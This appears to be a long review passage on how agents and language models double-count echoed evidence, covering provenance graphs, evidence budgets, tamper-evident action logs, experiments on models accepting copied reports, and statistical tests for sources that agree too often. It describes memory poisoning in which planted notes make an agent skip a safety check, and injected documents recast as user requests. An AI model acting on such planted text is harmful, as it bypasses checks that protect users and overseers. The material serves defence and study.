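For example, suppose that everyone starts at even odds and each of the first six nodes has evidence that doubles the odds. Node 1 holds odds of 2, node 5 holds 8 (from nodes 1, 3 and 5) and node 6 holds 16 (from nodes 1, 2, 4 and 6). If node 7 multiplies the odds from all three, it gets 256. If it uses the weights, it gets 8 × 16 / 2 = 64, which is correct for six doublings.

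Without the arrow from node 1 to node 7, node 7 receives only the reports 8 and 16, and their product, 128, counts node 1's evidence twice. Node 7 can detect the double counting from the graph, but it has no record of how strong node 1's evidence was, so it can't divide that evidence out. No weighting of the two reports can remove the double counting exactly.

Nodes 1 and 7 could be the same agent at different times, in which case deleting the arrow means the agent has forgotten what it first believed. By contrast, the agent that posted its valve estimate on a wiki still had the estimate but had no record that the wiki entry came from it. To remove an echo exactly, an agent needs both its original estimate and a record that the report came from it.

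In simulations of a ten-node company network, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles found that removing double counting cut the mean squared error of the senior manager's final estimate from 0.31 to 0.14. They also simulated a poll on the same network without one of the links needed to remove double counting exactly. Treating the reports as independent gave an error of 0.051. The best estimate that took the graph into account had an error of 0.025 with three of the ten reports and 0.012 with all ten. An agent that knows the graph can therefore correct part of the problem even with incomplete records.

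### Provenance graphs for AI agents

AI agents mostly exchange text, which seldom comes with a variance or a list of who influenced whom. Several papers from 2026 propose that agents keep such a list. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a *provenance graph* for an agent's memory, in which arrows run from each document, message or observation to whatever the agent derived from it. An item with no arrow leading into it is a root source. Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one accepted root and they have none in common. Without the first condition, two claims of unknown origin would count as independent because neither has any roots to share.

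Suppose the valve agent is 70% sure that the valve withstands 200 °C, and it finds four web pages that agree. One of the original sources behind these pages is the agent's own note from Monday.

| Item | Derived from | Roots | Independent of the agent's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief | Monday's note | note | |
| Wiki entry | Monday's note | note | No |
| Forum answer | Wiki entry | note | No |
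| Distributor's page | Laboratory test | test | Yes |
| Search summary | Forum answer and distributor's page | note, test | No |

If the agent gave each page a likelihood ratio of 4, its belief would rise from 70% to 99.8%. Under the rule, the agent counts only the distributor's page, and its belief rises to 90%. This assumes that the laboratory is right four times in five and that the distributor copied the laboratory's result correctly.

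The rule excludes the search summary even though it contains the laboratory's result. If the agent had found only the summary, it would have discarded real evidence. It would do better to trace the summary back to the laboratory's test and count the test instead.

The answer also depends on where the agent stops tracing. Monday's note is a root in this table, but the agent wrote it after reading a data sheet. If a reseller's page quoted the same data sheet, the page's root would be the data sheet and the agent's would be the note, so the page would pass as independent. Tracing the note back one more step would reveal the common origin. The page would still have some value as a second reading of a badly scanned document, but less than a separate test would.

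He and Yu also label each item by type, such as an observed event, somebody's statement or a hypothesis, and forbid the agent to relabel a model's guess as an observation. They worry about agents that condense their memories. An agent might read an untrusted document claiming that its user wants some data made public, summarise this into its profile of the user, and later tell the user, "You asked me to share this." If the summary keeps its link to the document, the agent can see that the request came from the document, not the user. If a root turns out to be false, the agent can withdraw every claim that depends on it, unless the claim has another complete line of support.

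So far, He and Yu have tested the idea on only 24 handwritten cases. Their program let none of the 19 unsafe statements through without qualification and kept all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19. This shows that the program follows its specification on those cases. It does not yet trace a full graph or extract claims from ordinary prose, and a working agent would need to do both.

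### Evidence budgets

An agent also needs to know how much evidence several related reports provide together. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, study this for robots that work beside people and combine the outputs of several vision models before acting. They first prove that an agent can't work this out from the outputs alone. Two identical readings might come from one photograph analysed twice or from two photographs. A rule that uses only the readings must give the same answer in both cases, so the agent has to get the provenance from somewhere else.

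Their method assigns each report units of evidence for each possible answer. It groups reports with a common parent, such as the same photograph. For each answer, it counts only the smallest amount given by any report in the group, and the agent then adds up the groups' amounts. Suppose two analyses of one photograph give 3 and 2 units for "safe" and 1 and 2 units for "unsafe". The method counts 2 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", even if the first analysis is repeated eight times. If a second photograph contributes 2 and 1, the totals are 4 and 2, whereas counting all three analyses separately would give 7 and 4.

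Taking the minimum follows from two requirements. A report on its own should keep its full evidence, and adding a report to a group should never increase the group's total. Any member could have arrived first, so for each answer, the total can't exceed the evidence from any one member. The minimum is the largest total that satisfies this.

This wastes information, because a second look at a photograph can reveal something that the first one missed, and a single careless analysis lowers the result for its whole group. Jin and colleagues present the minimum as a rule for counting evidence and don't claim that it gives the best predictions. In four of 12 tests on a set of handwritten digits, wrongly counting copies as separate evidence made the system's probabilities more accurate on two standard measures, but made it worse at ranking which of its answers to trust. Better predictions therefore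 don't prove that an agent has counted its evidence correctly. In another test, the researchers copied each output up to eight times, and none of the 720 resulting decisions changed for any model. The arithmetic guarantees this result, so the test confirms only that the program works as designed.

A link missing from the records splits a group in two and can raise the total, while a spurious or indirect link merges groups and can lower it. In the valve example, the search summary shares one root with the wiki entry and another with the distributor's page, so this method would put all four pages into one group and the laboratory test would no longer count separately. He and Yu's rule avoids this by comparing claims in pairs. An agent that uses budgets should probably leave out mixed summaries before it forms the groups. Otherwise, anyone could cancel a genuine confirmation by publishing a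 page that cites both sides.

### Checking memory against what happened

An agent's own memory can also mislead it. If someone with access to the memory plants a note that the agent has already carried out a safety check, the agent may take the note as its own and skip the check. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes a defence in which the code that performs the agent's actions keeps a separate log and adds an entry only when a check runs. Before the agent may skip a check, ordinary software looks in the log for an entry recording that check on that particular item. If there isn't one, the agent has to do the check, however the note is worded.

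Each log entry includes a code computed from its contents, the previous entry's code, and a secret key. Anyone who adds or alters an entry without the key breaks this chain of codes.

Rahman and Kim tested this on three language models, using planted notes reworded to look ordinary. None of 300 attempts succeeded against any of the models, and the log never blocked an agent that had actually done the check. Signing the memory entries gave no protection because the attacker controlled a component with permission to write to memory, so the false notes carried valid signatures. The work has not been peer reviewed and the models are old, but this matters less than usual because the defence doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

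The defence covers only the decisions its designers connect to the log. Unless entries expire, an old entry still justifies skipping a check after the facts have changed. The log also proves only that a check ran, not that its result was right.

The same idea would help detect echoes if the log also included what the agent publishes. With a record of its post to the wiki, the valve agent could have recognised the entry as its own on Thursday. Such logs seem rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and found few reports of records protected against tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole chain from source to final answer. Their selection was not exhaustive, so they may have missed relevant work.

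Wang and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a complete log. A false memory can cause an action without giving any evidence for it. Even with a log of everything that influenced an answer, the agent still has to work out which of those influences support the answer.

### Claimed and authenticated provenance

Everything so far assumes that the records are true. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish *claimed provenance*, the origin stated in a message, from *authenticated provenance*, the origin someone has established by means outside the text. A message's position in the conversation format, such as the slot reserved for the output of a calculator or search tool, falls between the two. Position is better evidence of origin than a bare claim only if outsiders can't write to that slot.

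Kawada and Kellis argue that a text can't prove its origin to a reader who sees nothing else. The reader's judgement depends only on the text, so two identical texts must receive the same judgement. If an adversary can write exactly what an honest laboratory would have written, the reader has to give the forgery as much credit as the real report. If the adversary also produces each possible text as often as the laboratory does, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and reading the text leaves the odds on its origin unchanged. Adding a line such as "verified by the laboratory" doesn't help, since the adversary can add it too.

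A cryptographic tag avoids this problem by relying on a secret key that the adversary doesn't have. With a *message authentication code*, the sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver, who also has the key, recomputes the code and compares the two. Someone without the key has almost no chance of producing the right code. The comparison must happen in software outside the text that the agent reads, because an agent that merely reads a sentence saying the code was valid is again relying on claimed provenance.

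A valid tag shows that someone with the key produced this exact message. As He and Yu point out, it doesn't show that they were honest or correct. It also doesn't show that their information was independent of anyone else's, since two companies can each sign a statement copied from the same wiki page. A genuine tag can also belong to something else. When Rahman and Kim tried a weaker version of their log that didn't record which item each check was for, a genuine check of one item let the agent skip the check on another.

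An agent that tags everything it publishes with a signature can recognise an exact copy as its own wherever it appears, even if it no longer remembers writing it. But changing a single word breaks the match. Tags and logs also help only if the agent acts on them, and a language model may not give a source label the right weight.

### What provenance misses

People often repeat what they have read without saying where they read it. If a blogger rewrites the wiki entry and leaves out the link, the graph will show his post as a new root, and the agent will become overconfident because it counts its own guess as confirmation. Under He and Yu's rule, the agent can refuse to accept undocumented pages as roots. The post then has no roots and can't confirm anything. But most web pages don't document their sources, so an agent that did this consistently would have few pages left to use.

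As a compromise, the agent can estimate the probability of a hidden link. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the post repeats its own note, it can treat the blogger as a source with an echo rate of 0.5, which lowers the post's likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.5. This works for one post, but ten posts may all have copied the same note, so the agent shouldn't multiply ten ratios of 1.5.

Colluding sources are harder to catch because they can give each false report its own root. A swindler who has learned what the agent expects could set up three companies, each with its own key, and have each sign a different invented test. The tags would be valid and the sets of roots would not overlap. The reports would still be echoes, but only the swindler would know that they depend on the agent's expectations. The agent can make this more difficult by accepting only roots that are hard to fake, such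 as readings from a known instrument or reports from laboratories that it has identified in some other way.

Finally, honest sources with separate roots can make the same error. Two laboratories might test the valve independently and both report that it withstands 200 °C, because the manufacturer sent each of them a sample from the same unusually good batch. Neither laboratory copied the other or knew what the agent believed, so a correct graph would show two independent confirmations. Jin and colleagues say that their groups do not guarantee statistical independence. Someone would have to test a valve from a different batch to discover the problem.

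## How language models treat repeated evidence and claims they already favour

A language model may ignore a record of where reports came from. Researchers have tested how models respond when several reports trace back to one source, and whether models are more easily misled by errors they already tended to make, which are the errors an echoing source repeats. All six studies in this section are preprints.

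### Copied news reports

Newspapers often reprint agency stories. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because the sample left out most of the collection. They then tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Each model read one or more invented news reports and said whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

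| What the model read | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Phi-4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
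| Three identical reports, with a table listing their common source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 clearly treated copies of a report as confirmation. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash had little room for an increase because it already accepted almost any single report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports influenced them whether or not the claims were true.

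Since copies add no evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have accepted about 64% of the claims after reading the note, but it accepted none, and no true claims either. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. Labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. A false note that identical reports were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance. A provenance label can therefore stop this model from accepting a copied false claim, but a mistaken label can make it reject a true one.

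More copies did not always persuade the models more. With ten identical reports, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for Phi-4. Prompt length doesn't explain the fall for Phi-4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Phi-4 also accepted fewer claims (55%) when the three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, perhaps because identical text from rival organisations looks suspicious.

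Kawada and Kellis got a different result when they gave nine models the same message twice during arithmetic problems. The exact repeat had little further effect on most of the models. A different message supporting the same answer had more effect than a repeat, but less than the first message. The studies are partly compatible, because the repeated message came from a single tool, and repeats from a single outlet likewise had no effect on Llama 3.2. But they did affect Phi-4, so the number of apparent sources can't fully explain the difference. The models and tasks also differed. A model can calculate an arithmetic answer without the messages, but its only information about an invented person comes from the reports.

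### Recognising a shared source without allowing for it

A model may fail to discount repeated evidence because it doesn't notice the repetition, or because it notices but doesn't adjust. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, separated these possibilities using medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several papers, which may report different details but are still one study. For example, the STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab produced both a main report and a later analysis. Another trial, ARISE, tested the same drug on different patients.

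Researchers showed GPT-5.5 the main report of the STRIVE trial and asked which of two further papers came from an independent study. It correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate conversations to combine the main report with the later analysis of the same trial, it marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same with two other sets of trials, on asthma and kidney disease. Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern in some tests. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B identified the independent trial only half the time, no better than guessing.

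GPT-5.5 stopped making this error when it was instructed to group the papers by trial. In each of two further sets of papers, its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. This suggests that it could tell which papers belonged together but didn't do so unless the task called for it. The other models responded less consistently, and some gave so many badly formatted answers that the researchers couldn't measure the effect. The study covers 14 medical topics, only a few of which test shared origins directly. Repeated attempts on the same papers show how stable an answer is, but not whether the result would hold for other topics.

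Counting sources correctly may not lead a model to the right level of confidence either. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on networks of linked records, in which one laboratory observation might appear in a results table, a conclusion and a summary. It used 800 fictional claims, 200 of them for the final test, and varied the number of paths leading to a claim separately from the number of original sources. Replacing a single path with five paths from the same source raised Qwen3-4B's confidence from 88% to 95%. Replacing that one source with five separate sources added less than half a percentage point. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 mini became slightly less confident with the extra paths and more confident with the extra sources, as if repetition were a reason for doubt. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, barely responded to either change.

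The models' source counts did not match these changes in confidence. With one source and five paths, Qwen3-8B reported five sources although its confidence had fallen, and Qwen3-4B reported none although its confidence had risen. Asking a model how many sources it has is therefore a poor way to measure how much weight it gives them.

Copies also waste an agent's effort. In another test, the models could make six moves, choosing which links to follow. When the researchers added extra paths from one supporting source, all four models spent a larger share of their moves on evidence they had already seen, with increases of 6 to 39 percentage points. The effect on accuracy was inconsistent, with GPT-5 mini losing 62 points and Qwen3-8B gaining 30. Some of these changes may reflect differences in answer formatting, since the researchers counted malformed answers as wrong.

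### Telling a model to count each source once

An instruction to count each source only once can discard real evidence, as an evidence budget can. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this loss in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems that have an exact answer. In each problem, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, but reports from the same source may tend to be right or wrong together. The prompt includes the strength of this correlation and the other figures needed to calculate the correct probability.

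If the correlation is 0, three agreeing reports from one source count as much as three independent reports and should move an agent from even odds to 86% sure. If the correlation is 1, the reports are copies that together count as one, and should make the agent only 65% sure. In between, the second and third reports add something, but less than the first.

The researchers tested six models on 2,976 problems each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, and GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to its prior. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this affected Haiku's error, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability.

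| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Without the instruction, Haiku treated three reports that were exact copies almost as three independent ones. The instruction nearly eliminated its error on these, but tripled its error when the reports were unrelated. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. Their answers were already correct, so following it could only hurt them, and their errors rose from almost zero to 0.044 when the reports were unrelated. Luna improved by 0.014 on the same problems, although its answer matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases. An agent's designer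 therefore can't judge whether such an instruction helps by checking whether the model obeys it.

A gentler note stated that copies add nothing, but that separate reports from one source may add something, depending on how they came about. This note was safer, never raising the error of any of the four closed models by more than 0.0002, but with exact copies it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003. The two open models also responded differently to the strict instruction, which helped Qwen2.5-32B at every correlation but hurt Gemma 3 27B at low correlations and helped it with exact copies.

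Real agents seldom know the correlation between reports. When the researchers replaced the exact figures with a verbal description, Opus matched the answer based on full information in only 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. No agent could reliably match that answer without the figures, so not every mismatch was a mistake. But the near-perfect results with exact figures show only that the strongest models can handle dependence when told exactly how much there is.

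### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores notes about provenance, its designers can change its input instead. Metales and colleagues grouped articles that appeared to be copies and gave the model only the earliest one from each group. Ordinary text comparison found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten. The researchers therefore added a test that treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. This test caught 91% of Phi-4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent articles about the same event. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, probably because journalists add details of their own.

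The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and compared what models accepted with and without the copies. Phi-4 accepted 57% of the false claims that spread through reprints when it saw every article, and 9% when it saw one per group. For claims that spread through rewrites, its acceptance fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% if the rewriter had invented extra details. (The result for reprints is somewhat flattering, because the researchers had used the same text comparison to find those reprints in the first place.)

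Removing copies also made the models accept fewer true claims. The share fell from 51% to 49% for Phi-4 and from 34% to 24% for Llama 3.2, which had needed the repetition to believe them. In a separate simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least from this because one report was usually enough to convince it. Removing copies also had almost no effect on belief in false claims from two sources that had agreed on a lie without copying each other's text.

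A few missed copies can undo much of the benefit. If a lie has ten copies and the detector catches each with 92% probability, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that it will miss at least one, which would then look like a second source. In practice, the detector's misses on rewrites clustered around a few original articles, so fewer lies got through than this calculation suggests.

Wang and colleagues found that merging equivalent paths in their GraphEcho networks almost eliminated the effect of repetition on the model's confidence, while the model still responded to distinct sources. They also trained Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for answering correctly, counting sources correctly and visiting new ones, and penalising repeats. Its accuracy on the fictional claims rose by 41.5 percentage points, but it learned to stop early. When six sources were available, it reached about a third of them, down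 from more than four-fifths before training. On real scientific claims, it still repeated itself less, but its accuracy fell.

### Several agents reading the same feed

Models can also appear to confirm a claim that none of their sources made. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,090 rumours about six news events. For each rumour, they arranged true fragments into social media posts that hinted at it without stating it as a fact. One set of posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

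The researchers tested 14 models, running each one five separate times on every rumour. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when the researchers took a majority vote of the five runs or asked another model to review their reports alongside the posts. The five runs had all read the same posts and could all fill the same gap in the same way, so their agreement added little evidence. In the Merabet example, all five runs agreed, and so did the reviewing model.

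Tracing sources would not catch this error, because every fragment is true and the false step occurs in the model's own reasoning. The researchers built a monitor that warns the model when no single post directly supports the conclusion. In four models, this raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. The check suits simple claims best, because a sound conclusion may need two posts together, and the monitor could wrongly flag it.

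### Errors that match the model's own

To test whether a model's own beliefs affect which errors it accepts, Kawada and Kellis measured the probability the model gave to each answer before they showed it any suggestion. They sampled 48 answers to each problem to find the model's most frequent mistake. They then suggested either this mistake or another wrong answer about as far from the correct one, and recorded whether the model adopted the suggestion. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, and used nine of the models in the main arithmetic tests.

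All nine models adopted their own most frequent mistake more readily than the comparison answers. Gemma-4-31B adopted its mistake 65% of the time and the comparison answers 6% of the time. For the two largest Llama models, the rates were 99% and 63% to 66%. The smallest gap was 6 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B, which accepted almost any answer. The models were vulnerable because they had already given this mistake a higher probability than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems tested.

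Kawada and Kellis describe the change in a model's beliefs with the formula

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^w · exp(φ(y)).

Here q(y) is the probability the model gave to answer y before seeing the evidence e, and p(y | e) is the probability afterwards. The exponent w is the weight of the model's prior, and φ(y) is the push from the evidence. In the simple version of the formula, this push affects only the suggested answer, though in practice some of it spilled over to nearby answers. If v is the suggested answer and t the true one, the odds become

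p(v | e) / p(t | e) = (q(v) / q(t))^w · exp(φ(v)).

Under Bayes' rule, the weight w on a model's prior is 1, and exp(φ(v)) is the likelihood ratio. All nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their priors too little weight. The weight was 0.30 to 0.85 when a suggestion came from the user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it appeared as a tool's output. Wording alone also mattered. Every model adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user only claimed to believe it.

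Models underweight their priors yet are most easily persuaded of what they already favour, and these two tendencies are compatible. Suppose a model considers one wrong answer as likely as the truth and another only a hundredth as likely. If a suggestion multiplies the odds by 10, Bayes' rule gives odds of 10 to 1 for the favoured error and 1 to 10 for the unlikely one. If the model instead gives its prior a weight of 0.5, it takes the square root of the prior odds before multiplying. The favoured error still ends up at 10 to 1, but the unlikely one rises to even odds, which is ten times the odds Bayes' rule gives. The model is still more easily persuaded of the favoured error, as it would be at any weight above zero.

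Accepting a favoured claim more readily can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the source tends to make the same errors as the model. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers, the likelihood ratio for any particular answer is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 900. If half its errors are the same answer it has just given, the ratio is only 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 18. An agent that knew which errors the source usually made would correct for this, but the models in the experiment had no information about them.

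Two sources with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. A source that shares the model's training is likely to suggest the mistakes the model accepts most readily, and a source that repeats the model's own wrong answer is certain to do so. Kawada and Kellis point out that testing a model with arbitrary wrong answers can miss this danger.

### Adopting answers that the model has rejected

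Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopted wrong answers even when they could recognise them as wrong. They gave twelve models logic puzzles that involve setting each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When they suggested solutions that broke at least one condition, the models adopted 93% to 100% of them.

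In separate trials, the researchers asked the same models to check these solutions and let them write out their working. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet when solving the puzzles, the models still adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected, including all of them in the case of Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every solution. A model that rejects everything would also score highly on this check, so the researchers tested single conditions with both right and wrong answers. Eleven models did better than chance, some perfectly, while Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance.

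The same thing happened in physics and molecular biology, where models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, depending on the model and task. The exception was the easiest check, comparing one DNA strand with another letter by letter, where models that correctly rejected an answer adopted it less often.

Measurements inside two models suggest how this can happen. From the models' internal activity, researchers could tell whether a suggested answer had the same last digit as the correct one, with 84% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for Gemma-4-E4B. When they changed the activity that carried this information, Gemma's acceptance of suggested answers moved from 37% to 53% across the range of changes, while Llama's hardly moved. The information was at least as clear in Llama's activity as in Gemma's, but Llama did not use it in its answer.

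GPT-5.5 behaved similarly with papers from the same trial, answering a direct question correctly but not applying that answer to a related task. In both studies, the model did the checking and the related task in separate conversations, so it could not see its own verdict. Most of the models Kawada and Kellis tested also wrote very little before answering, even when they had room to work. Gemma-4-31B wrote more on some science problems. It adopted 45% of the wrong answers when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest, compared with 93% when it had to answer briefly. Longer working may have been easier on some problems than others, so this doesn't prove that it caused the improvement. Models that reason at length by default may do better, but a designer can also use a program that asks the model to check each suggestion first and withholds any it rejects.

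## Testing whether a source agrees too often

If an agent can't trace a source's reports to their origin, it can test whether the source agrees with it too often. The agent estimates how often an honest source would agree with it and counts how often this one has. It then calculates the probability that an honest source would agree at least that often.

### Yes-or-no questions

If the agent is right with probability p, the source is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If both are 85% accurate, this is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%, so over 40 questions they should disagree about ten times. The probability that they agree on all 40 is 0.745⁴⁰, or about 8 in a million. The probability that they agree on 38 or more is less than 1 in 1,000.

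| Accuracy of each observer | Expected agreement | Probability of 40 agreements in 40 | Agreements in a row needed to get below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 3 in 10 billion | 13 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 8 in a million | 24 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 99% | 98% | 45% | 346 |

Honest observers who are 99% accurate produce a perfect record almost half the time, so a perfect record is almost no evidence that a source agrees too often. An agent should instead test sources on questions that honest sources sometimes get wrong.

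An agent can put an upper limit on how often an honest source should agree with it, even without knowing how accurate the source is. A source that is never wrong agrees with the agent as often as the agent is right, and a less accurate one agrees less often. If the agent is 85% accurate, a source whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's has at most a 0.15% chance of agreeing with it on 40 questions in a row. The agent can estimate its own accuracy from past questions whose answers are now known. If it is overconfident, it will miss echoes, because it expects honest sources to agree with it more often than they would. An agent that wrongly believed it was 95% accurate would put the chance of 40 agreements in a row at up to 13%.

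If the correct answers come out later, the best test for copying is whether the source repeated the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent got six of the 40 questions wrong and the source gave the same six wrong answers. An honest source that is 85% accurate has about a 1 in 88,000 chance (0.15⁶) of doing this. It has a 0.4% chance of agreeing on the other 34 answers, so the six shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than the 34 shared correct answers. Shared mistakes are useful even on easy questions, since an honest source that is 99% accurate has only a 1% chance of repeating any given one.

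The agent also needs a prior to turn these figures into a probability that the source is honest, as in the earlier example of ten agreements and three explanations.

### Sensor readings

A *residual* is the difference between a sensor's reading and the agent's prediction of it. To judge whether the residuals are too small, the agent divides each one by the standard deviation it expects, squares the result and adds up the squares. If its assumptions are right, each square averages 1, so 20 of them should add up to about 20. If the residuals are also independent and normally distributed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. It then falls between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95% of cases, and is 5 or less in about one case in 3,600.

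Engineers use this test to tune Kalman filters, which track a changing quantity by correcting a prediction with each new measurement. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter "optimistic" if the sum is too high, because the errors are larger than predicted, and "pessimistic" if the sum is too low. A low sum usually means the engineer has overestimated the noise. If the agent assumes twice the true standard deviation, each square is a quarter of its proper size and the expected sum is 5.

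But a sensor that moves every reading halfway towards the agent's prediction also produces an expected sum of 5, as does one that repeats the prediction exactly in 15 readings and reports its actual measurements in the other five. The agent can recognise exact repetition because 15 of the residuals are zero. It can't tell from the residuals alone whether the sensor is moving its readings towards the prediction or the noise estimate is too high.

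An agent can also cause a low sum by ignoring surprising readings. Tracking systems often discard measurements that fall too far from the prediction. The remaining measurements lie closer to the prediction than the full set would, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against judging them by the usual standard. For example, if the agent discards everything beyond two standard deviations, 20 accepted readings should add up to about 15.5.

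### Alarms that stop

Alarms in control systems usually sound only when residuals are too large, because faults tend to push readings away from the prediction. An unusually low sum is also harder to notice. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that the measure can't fall below zero but has no upper limit.

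Someone who knows the threshold can do damage without crossing it. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who gradually falsifies the level readings from a chemical reactor. The controller responds by raising the real level, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. The alarm, which compares readings with predictions, does not sound before the level passes the safety limit.

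However, an alarm with a fixed threshold also goes off occasionally by chance, so a long run without an alarm can be informative. If honest noise sets it off at 5% of readings, the probability of 100 readings without an alarm is only 0.6%. If the false alarm rate is 1%, that probability is 37%, and the agent needs 459 readings without an alarm to bring it below 1%. An alarm that rarely goes off by chance is therefore poorly suited to this test, much as easy questions are.

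*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes attacks that keep every residual under the threshold, so that false alarms stop. The detector doesn't monitor its own alarm rate, but an operator might notice the change. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) makes the same point and adds that a careful attacker would keep false alarms at their usual rate.

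### When unanimity lowers confidence

The test so far covers one source's agreement with the agent, but several sources can also agree with one another because of a hidden fault that affects them all. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated how such a fault affects confidence in an identity parade, where witnesses try to pick a culprit out of six people.

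Based on experiments with simulated crimes, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that a small share of parades are biased, perhaps because the other people in the line don't fit the description. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The table shows their model's results for parades in which every witness picks the suspect, given a 50% probability of guilt before the parade.

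| Unanimous witnesses | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

Confidence in the suspect's guilt falls because ten honest witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only 0.14% of the time, while ten witnesses at a biased parade would all pick him 35% of the time. Ten identifications therefore suggest bias, even if bias is rare, and the probability of guilt falls back to its initial 50% but no lower. If witnesses at a biased parade were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would fall and then rise again as more witnesses picked him, because many weak pieces of evidence add up.

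Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that a court must acquit a defendant whom all its judges find guilty. One commenter on a blog post about the paper disputes this reading and argues that the passage is about keeping a case open to new evidence.

*Too good to be true* also examines a computer that tests whether numbers are prime, as encryption requires. Each round of the Rabin-Miller test accepts a non-prime number with a probability of at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. The paper estimates the probability of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, the memory error is the larger risk, and further rounds hardly help. After 64 rounds, the true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated one, unless the computer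 has error-correcting memory. Repeated agreement doesn't lower confidence in this case, but it can raise it only up to a limit.

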